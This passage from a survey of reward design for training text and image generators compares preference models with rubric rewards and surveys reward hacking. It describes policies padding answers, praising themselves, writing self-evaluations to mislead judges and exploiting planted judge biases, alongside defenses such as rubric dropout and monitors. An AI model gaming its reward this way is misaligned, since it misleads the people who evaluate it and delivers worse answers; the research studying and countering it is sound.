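| Preference and both checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |

The checklist alone did worst. The images lost fine detail, and some also lost the requested style or scenery, which shows that a list of required objects leaves out much of what makes a picture good. This is consistent with the RubricRL results, because three or four of RubricRL's ten criteria are reserved for visual quality and GenEval doesn't measure beauty.

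Even when trained on five million votes, the preference model was not sufficient by itself, but more votes improved its combination with the checklists. The policy that used both checklists won 53.7% of comparisons when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 votes, and 64.2% with the full set.

Ban and colleagues ran each condition once and reported the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. On 791 prompts from another source, adding the second checklist raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%. With the Arena model, the rewards ranked in a similar order on a second generator, Ideogram 4, although those runs included an extra reward for rendering text correctly. Preference training alone won 26.6% of comparisons, adding the first checklist raised this to 40.1%, and adding the second raised it to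 55.3%.

The strongest evidence comes from blind votes by Arena's visitors. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 before training to 1202 for the final version, a gap that means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, with a margin of error of 13 points on the new rating. The company that runs Arena also supplied the training votes and employs several of the researchers. More importantly, visitors never voted on a generator trained with only one kind of reward, so their votes confirm that combining the rewards improves the generators, but not that the combination works better than either kind alone.

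### One rubric for every prompt

Some methods learn a single readable rubric from human choices and use it for every prompt. *VisionReward* (2024), an early example for images and video, uses a vision-language model to answer a set of yes/no questions about the output. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers, with weights learned from preference data.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn the questions as well as the weights, from only 256 pairs of images. A model explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns the explanations into general criteria. A judge then estimates the probability that each image meets each criterion, and the method fits the weights $w_j$ so that

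$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,(s_{j,A}-s_{j,B})\Big)$$

matches the recorded choices. Suppose "the colours match the prompt" has a weight of 2 and "the lighting is realistic" has a weight of 1. If image A scores 0.9 and 0.5 on them and image B scores 0.4 and 0.8, the sum is 0.7 and the predicted chance that people prefer A is 67%. A penalty on large weights reduces those of redundant criteria to zero, which removes them. The method then looks at the pairs it still ranks wrongly and writes new criteria to explain them.

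This method also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but with readable criteria in place of a network's hidden features. Kao and colleagues report that it trained better generators than scalar reward models did, as measured on two prompt-following benchmarks. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also condenses preference pairs into one reusable rubric, but gives it to a judge that compares two images. The preferred image gets a fixed positive reward and the other gets a fixed negative one.

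A shared rubric takes little work to create and review, but it can't cover details specific to one prompt, such as a dog's sweater. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested replacing its prompt-specific checklist with 15 general questions, and the policy trained with them won 46.6% of comparisons against the original policy. Those questions were handwritten, so a learned rubric might do better.

### Editing and video

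An edited image must contain the requested change and also keep everything else the same. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) trains a reward model that reasons about whether an edit follows explicit principles, and reports substantial gains for two leading editors, FLUX.1-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit.

*Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (2026) deals with edits that combine several source images. One model scores the result on several dimensions and gives a reason for each score. A second model checks the reasons against the image, and the reward excludes any score whose reason the second model can't confirm. The method combines the dimensions with a geometric mean, so a beautiful image that doesn't follow the instruction can't score well. An edit with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary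 average would give it 0.63.

*CheckDistill* (2026) measures how much a checklist helps a small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, on MMRB2. The judge was right 55.8% of the time without help and 58.9% with a checklist. Accuracy rose to 70.6% when the judge also received ready-made verdicts on the checklist items, so most of the gain came from the verdicts. When the judge wrote both the checklist and the verdicts itself, it reached 62.4%, barely more than the 61.1% it got by writing a general explanation.

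For video, *RewardVerse* (2026) generates five weighted criteria for each caption and quality dimension, and a judge scores the video from 1 to 5 on each. If an example rubric used in training leads to a score more than half a point from the human rating, a model revises the rubric, up to five times. These editing and video projects mostly show that criteria can make a reward model more accurate or more selective. They are weaker evidence about which kind of reward trains a better generator.

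### What over-training does to images

Reward hacking is easy to see in images. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a FLUX.1-dev run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while the pictures became badly oversaturated from about step 160. Training with UnifiedReward failed in a similar way, but later. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies the tiny differences between HPSv2's scores for similar images. It instead rewards each image for winning comparisons with others in its group, which spreads the rewards out, and reports that the original visual style then survived long training.

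Preference models can also reward images of the wrong subject. Kao and colleagues used a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training with HPSv3 as the reward, the policy added a person who was not in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

Checklists produce different faults. In one Arena prompt, children's toys should appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The policy trained on the first checklist plus either PickScore or the Arena model also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table, apparently because an obvious toy is easier for a judge to recognise. The second checklist discourages such additions, but applying it to every prompt also removed harmless background detail and left some subjects against flat white. With the Arena preference model, the win rate was 60.5% when the checklist applied to every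 prompt and 64.2% when it applied only to strict prompts.

The policy trained with both checklists still made mistakes. Ban and colleagues examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring problems: unrequested, garbled text and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asked for an illustration. They wrote a detector question for each. To detect the drift, the judge compares the new image with one from the untrained model, because a change in style is hard to see from a single image.

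When a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference reward for that image but leaves a negative one unchanged, and an image without the fault gets no extra reward. When the researchers instead added points for passing the detectors, the win rate with the Arena model fell from 63.5% to 52.6%, presumably because passing the detectors became a goal in itself. The detectors alone didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them. Averaging the parameters of the policies trained with and without detectors raised it to 66.0%, perhaps because the two policies made different mistakes.

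*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that rewards for human preference and rewards for matching the prompt both contribute to unrealistic images with visible artefacts. Combining several rewards only partly prevents this. The study reports that adding a small reward model that only penalises artefacts, trained on curated examples, made images more realistic in several training set-ups.

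## How each kind of reward is gamed

Gaming is harder to spot in text than in images, because a padded or flattering answer can look like careful work, whereas an oversaturated picture looks wrong at a glance. To detect it in text, researchers therefore track both the reward being optimized and a separate measure of quality during training.

### Length and style in scalar models

A scalar model learns any feature that helps it predict people's choices. Suppose labellers usually preferred the more thorough of two kettle notices, and thorough notices were usually longer. The model could then predict most of their choices from length alone, because the comparisons don't record which feature mattered. Headings and a confident tone can earn credit in the same way.

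This does little harm on ordinary notices, where longer text tends to be more thorough. But training can increase length without adding thoroughness, because repeating a paragraph is easier than finding something useful to add. In the checklist study, correcting for response length removed about half of Skywork's lead over the checklists on AlpacaEval.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this problem. Human labels for so many responses would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

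They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ is the original model. If every response that the policy writes is 1,000 times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_0$, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score during PPO training closely followed

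$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gold score rises by a total of 1.8 as the divergence grows to about 20. It then falls, and at a divergence of about 148 the policy is no better than it was at the start. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising the whole time.

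Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Policies at the same divergence had the same gold score with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

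Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Under fairly mild assumptions, the real share of any gain in the proxy score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, 75% of the gain in proxy score is real, so quality would still rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. The gold score fell, so the reward models must have made another kind of error, perhaps overrating unusual responses that only training produces.

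Over-optimisation also occurs in preference training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the win rate at a given divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length is therefore not the only feature a policy can exploit.

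### Errors among the best responses

Not every error in a reward matters equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses do most of the damage. Their starting point is the policy that best balances a reward $r$ against a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because of the exponential, training raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses far more than that of other responses. Mistakes in ranking poor responses have little effect because the trained policy rarely generates them.

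To calculate the effect, Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the original model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also assume that a faulty reward puts the responses in the wrong order but leaves the spread of scores unchanged. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, and the policy's average true quality is

$$Q = \frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

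where $g(u)$ is the true quality of a response with reward $u$. The table applies this formula to three rewards. One ranks every response correctly, one reverses the order within the worse half, and one reverses the order within the better half. The original model's average quality is 0.5.

| KL divergence | Correct ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
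| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the worse half soon stops mattering. Reversing the better half produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

The argument applies to both scalar models and rubrics, but its assumptions exclude some common faults. It treats the reward as a function of true quality alone, so two equally good kettle notices must get the same score even if one is twice as long. It also excludes ties, which are common among good responses scored with a rubric.

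Zhang and colleagues tried to improve rubrics where, according to the theory, improvement matters most. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compared two high-scoring responses from other models and revised the rubric to distinguish them. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

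The table shows win rates against that model and how often the response with the higher rubric score was also the one GPT-4.1 preferred. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied pairs from several strong models.

| Rubric | Win rate, medicine | Win rate, finance | Agreement on strong responses | Agreement on weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
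| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Revised with four varied great pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Comparing great responses helped more than comparing good ones, and most of the improvement in agreement was on strong responses, as the theory predicts. Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the strong pairs, partly because ties counted as errors. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics revised only once, peaked early and declined quickly. Policies trained with the repeatedly revised rubrics declined much later.

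GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, a deliberate choice so that the rubric writer and the judge would not have different preferences. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, from 30.0% to 35.1%.

*Chasing the Tail* says in its abstract that rubric rewards substantially reduce over-optimisation, but its experiments compare rubrics only with other rubrics. They show that better rubrics delay over-optimisation, but not whether a scalar model would have failed sooner. Zhang and colleagues report that 5,000 responses from stronger models didn't help a scalar model guide the policy, though they acknowledge that other teams have trained scalar models successfully on up to 20 million such samples.

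### Credit that stronger judges reject

A policy trained on rubric rewards can exploit the judge's mistakes and whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. On medical responses from the untrained model, 82.9% of the weak judge's verdicts and 92.1% of the strong judge's matched the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

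Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. Suppose the judge newly credits a kettle notice for the warning, the phone number and the model name, which have a total weight of 8. If the panel rejects only the phone number, which has a weight of 2, because it is a fax number, the exploitation rate is 2/8, or 25%.

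With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% with the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

These percentages include random judge errors as well as learned tricks. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few new valid credits, so random errors make up more of the total. The reward curves are clearer evidence of gaming. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score also peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, whereas the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed near that score.

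Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and grouped the explanations into three types of error:

| Error | Share of cases | Example for a kettle notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the phone number but not the required opening hours |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Offers a refund, and the judge infers a warning to stop using the kettle |
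| Accepting something related but less exact | 29.4% | Mentions a heating problem when the criterion requires the exact fault |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both. Most errors of the first type involved criteria that joined two requirements, so limiting each criterion to one requirement might prevent some of them.

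### Correct verdicts and worse answers

The strong judge reduced this kind of exploitation but didn't ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers changed.

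| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric fell overall in all four main runs, though with the strong judge they fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

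The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. The researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, with 70.6% for facts and the rest for disclaimers and style. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or forbid something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. The kettle rubric has the same imbalance, with eight of its ten points for including something.

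During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the content-seeking criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of criteria against faults that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Responses that met more of the content-seeking criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy apparently made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

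The same pattern appeared more weakly with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which give 76.1% of their weight to content-seeking criteria. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on those prompts. This fits the explanation, but the analysis is correlational, and nobody retrained the policy with rebalanced rubrics. The ProRubric experiments suggest that adding up separate verdicts also contributes to the drop in quality.

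The judging without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral either. Its instructions told the judge to rate the qualities in the table and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training encouraged. The panel's verdicts on single criteria agreed with medical and science experts about as well as HealthBench's human graders agree with one another. But no experts checked the overall preferences, and each configuration was trained only once.

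### Planted biases in a judge

In ordinary training, a judge's biases overlap, so researchers can't easily tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known bias. Their system, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

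$R_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal rubric score. $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. Because the system records the two parts of the reward separately, researchers can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus.

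The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following prompts and on medical prompts. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in medicine, perhaps because the policy rarely produced these features by chance.

The table shows the step at which exploitation began. The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means good responses had the feature less often than other responses. The last column gives the trained policy's score on IFBench for instruction following or HealthBench for medicine.

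| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |

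Without a planted bias, the trained policies scored 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench. Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most damage. Within each task, the policy learned a trick sooner when good responses already tended to contain it, because the clean reward then reinforced it along with the good work. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

Tricks spread faster when the policy could perform them more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required words every time but the required format only 66% of the time. The format trick took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring responses, while the other tricks typically gained at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps.

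The policies that exploited a bias lost little on Arena-Hard, and some scored higher than the policy trained without a bias. A developer who tested only general chat might therefore miss the problem. Real biases are probably smaller than a bonus of 0.5 and mixed together, so gaming in ordinary training may be slower and harder to identify. The clean judge may also have biases that nobody planted.

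### Criteria against known tricks

A stronger judge can recognise a fax number, but it can't mark down padding that no criterion forbids, so developers can add a criterion for each trick they discover. Mahmoud and colleagues cite AdvancedIF, a 2025 project on instruction following, in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to mislead the judge. Its researchers added criteria that penalise such tricks. Huang and colleagues' rule against praising the question or the answer works the same way.

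These criteria target behaviour that somebody has already noticed, and the policy may then find another trick. A broader criterion, such as the checklist study's requirement for a direct and suitable response, can cover more cases. That study doesn't report a run that removes only this item. In the ProRubric study, however, adding a similar criterion to weighted-sum rewards in medicine recovered less than a third of the lost appropriateness. When a rubric has 30 criteria, a policy can still gain more reward from the other 29 than from this one.

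### Dropping criteria at random

Developers can also make a trick less reliable without knowing what it is. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. If the policy learns to open every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, the summary earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still checks the whole rubric, so the method doesn't reduce the amount of judging.

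The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on other prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tokens cost 20 times as much. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every response reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

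The table shows Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, after most policies had peaked.

| Policy size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

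The science gains are fairly large, but the medical ones may be noise. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout runs, the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped. The original run had shown the largest medical gain, but the repeat scored 23.1, slightly below the policy without dropout. The 8B medical policy did worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, presumably because too little of the rubric remained.

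Long rubrics often have several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria reward the same summary and ordinary dropout removes each with a 50% chance, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of policy size and subject. In the same study, giving more weight to criteria that separate the rollouts well, as POW3R does, lowered the 8B medical score to 27.0, perhaps because the policy was already gaming those criteria.

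Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With dropout, the 8B science policies still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 without it. Peak scores were about the same either way, so a developer who recognised the peak and stopped there would do better than one who used dropout and kept training.

### Knowing when to stop

The training reward doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising afterwards. Regular tests with a stronger judge can locate the peak, but they take more compute. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute, called the self-internalisation gap. Like rubric-guided self-distillation, it relies on a model answering much better when it can read the rubric. The gap measures how far the policy has learned to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

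At each check, the policy writes ten responses to every test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds these responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. When the gap stops narrowing, training has probably stopped helping.

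Over each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. In medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping where the training reward was highest. The difference was small because the panel's score declined only slightly after its peak. It could be much larger in runs like the *Rubric Dropout* science experiment, where scores collapsed, but nobody has reported using the gap there.

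The gap can't reveal a flawed rubric, because the policy is measured against responses written to satisfy that same rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. To catch that problem, developers need ratings of whole answers, preferably from people.

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches the training record for reward exploitation. It reads prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards, compares early responses with late ones, and narrows down when a suspicious feature began to spread. Its best version's estimate of when exploitation began was off by an average of 20 steps across the six CHERRL runs. Monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to detect exploitation in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias, so the agent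 hasn't yet been tested on the mixture of biases in ordinary training.

### Comparing the two rewards at the same distance

A direct test of which reward is harder to game would train copies of the same model, one with each reward, and compare their true quality at the same KL divergence from the original. Comparing them after the same number of steps can mislead, because a reward that produces weak updates keeps the policy close to the original model and may seem harder to game than it is.

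None of the experiments on gaming described here compares rubric rewards with scalar reward models at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues measured quality against KL divergence, but only for scalar models. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tracked rubric rewards by training step, without a scalar model for comparison. The ProRubric study varied the KL penalty but compared only different ways of scoring with a rubric. Feng and colleagues trained image generators with both kinds of reward under the same settings, but did not match the generators' KL divergence.

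A fair comparison of how easily the two rewards are gamed would need the same training algorithm for both, since Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a similar gain with far more KL divergence from the original model than picking the best of several responses. Equal divergence still wouldn't guarantee equal pressure on the two rewards, because a policy can move a long way from the original model through changes that affect neither reward nor quality. People who see neither the rubric nor the scalar score should judge quality, because a model judge might share the biases of either reward.
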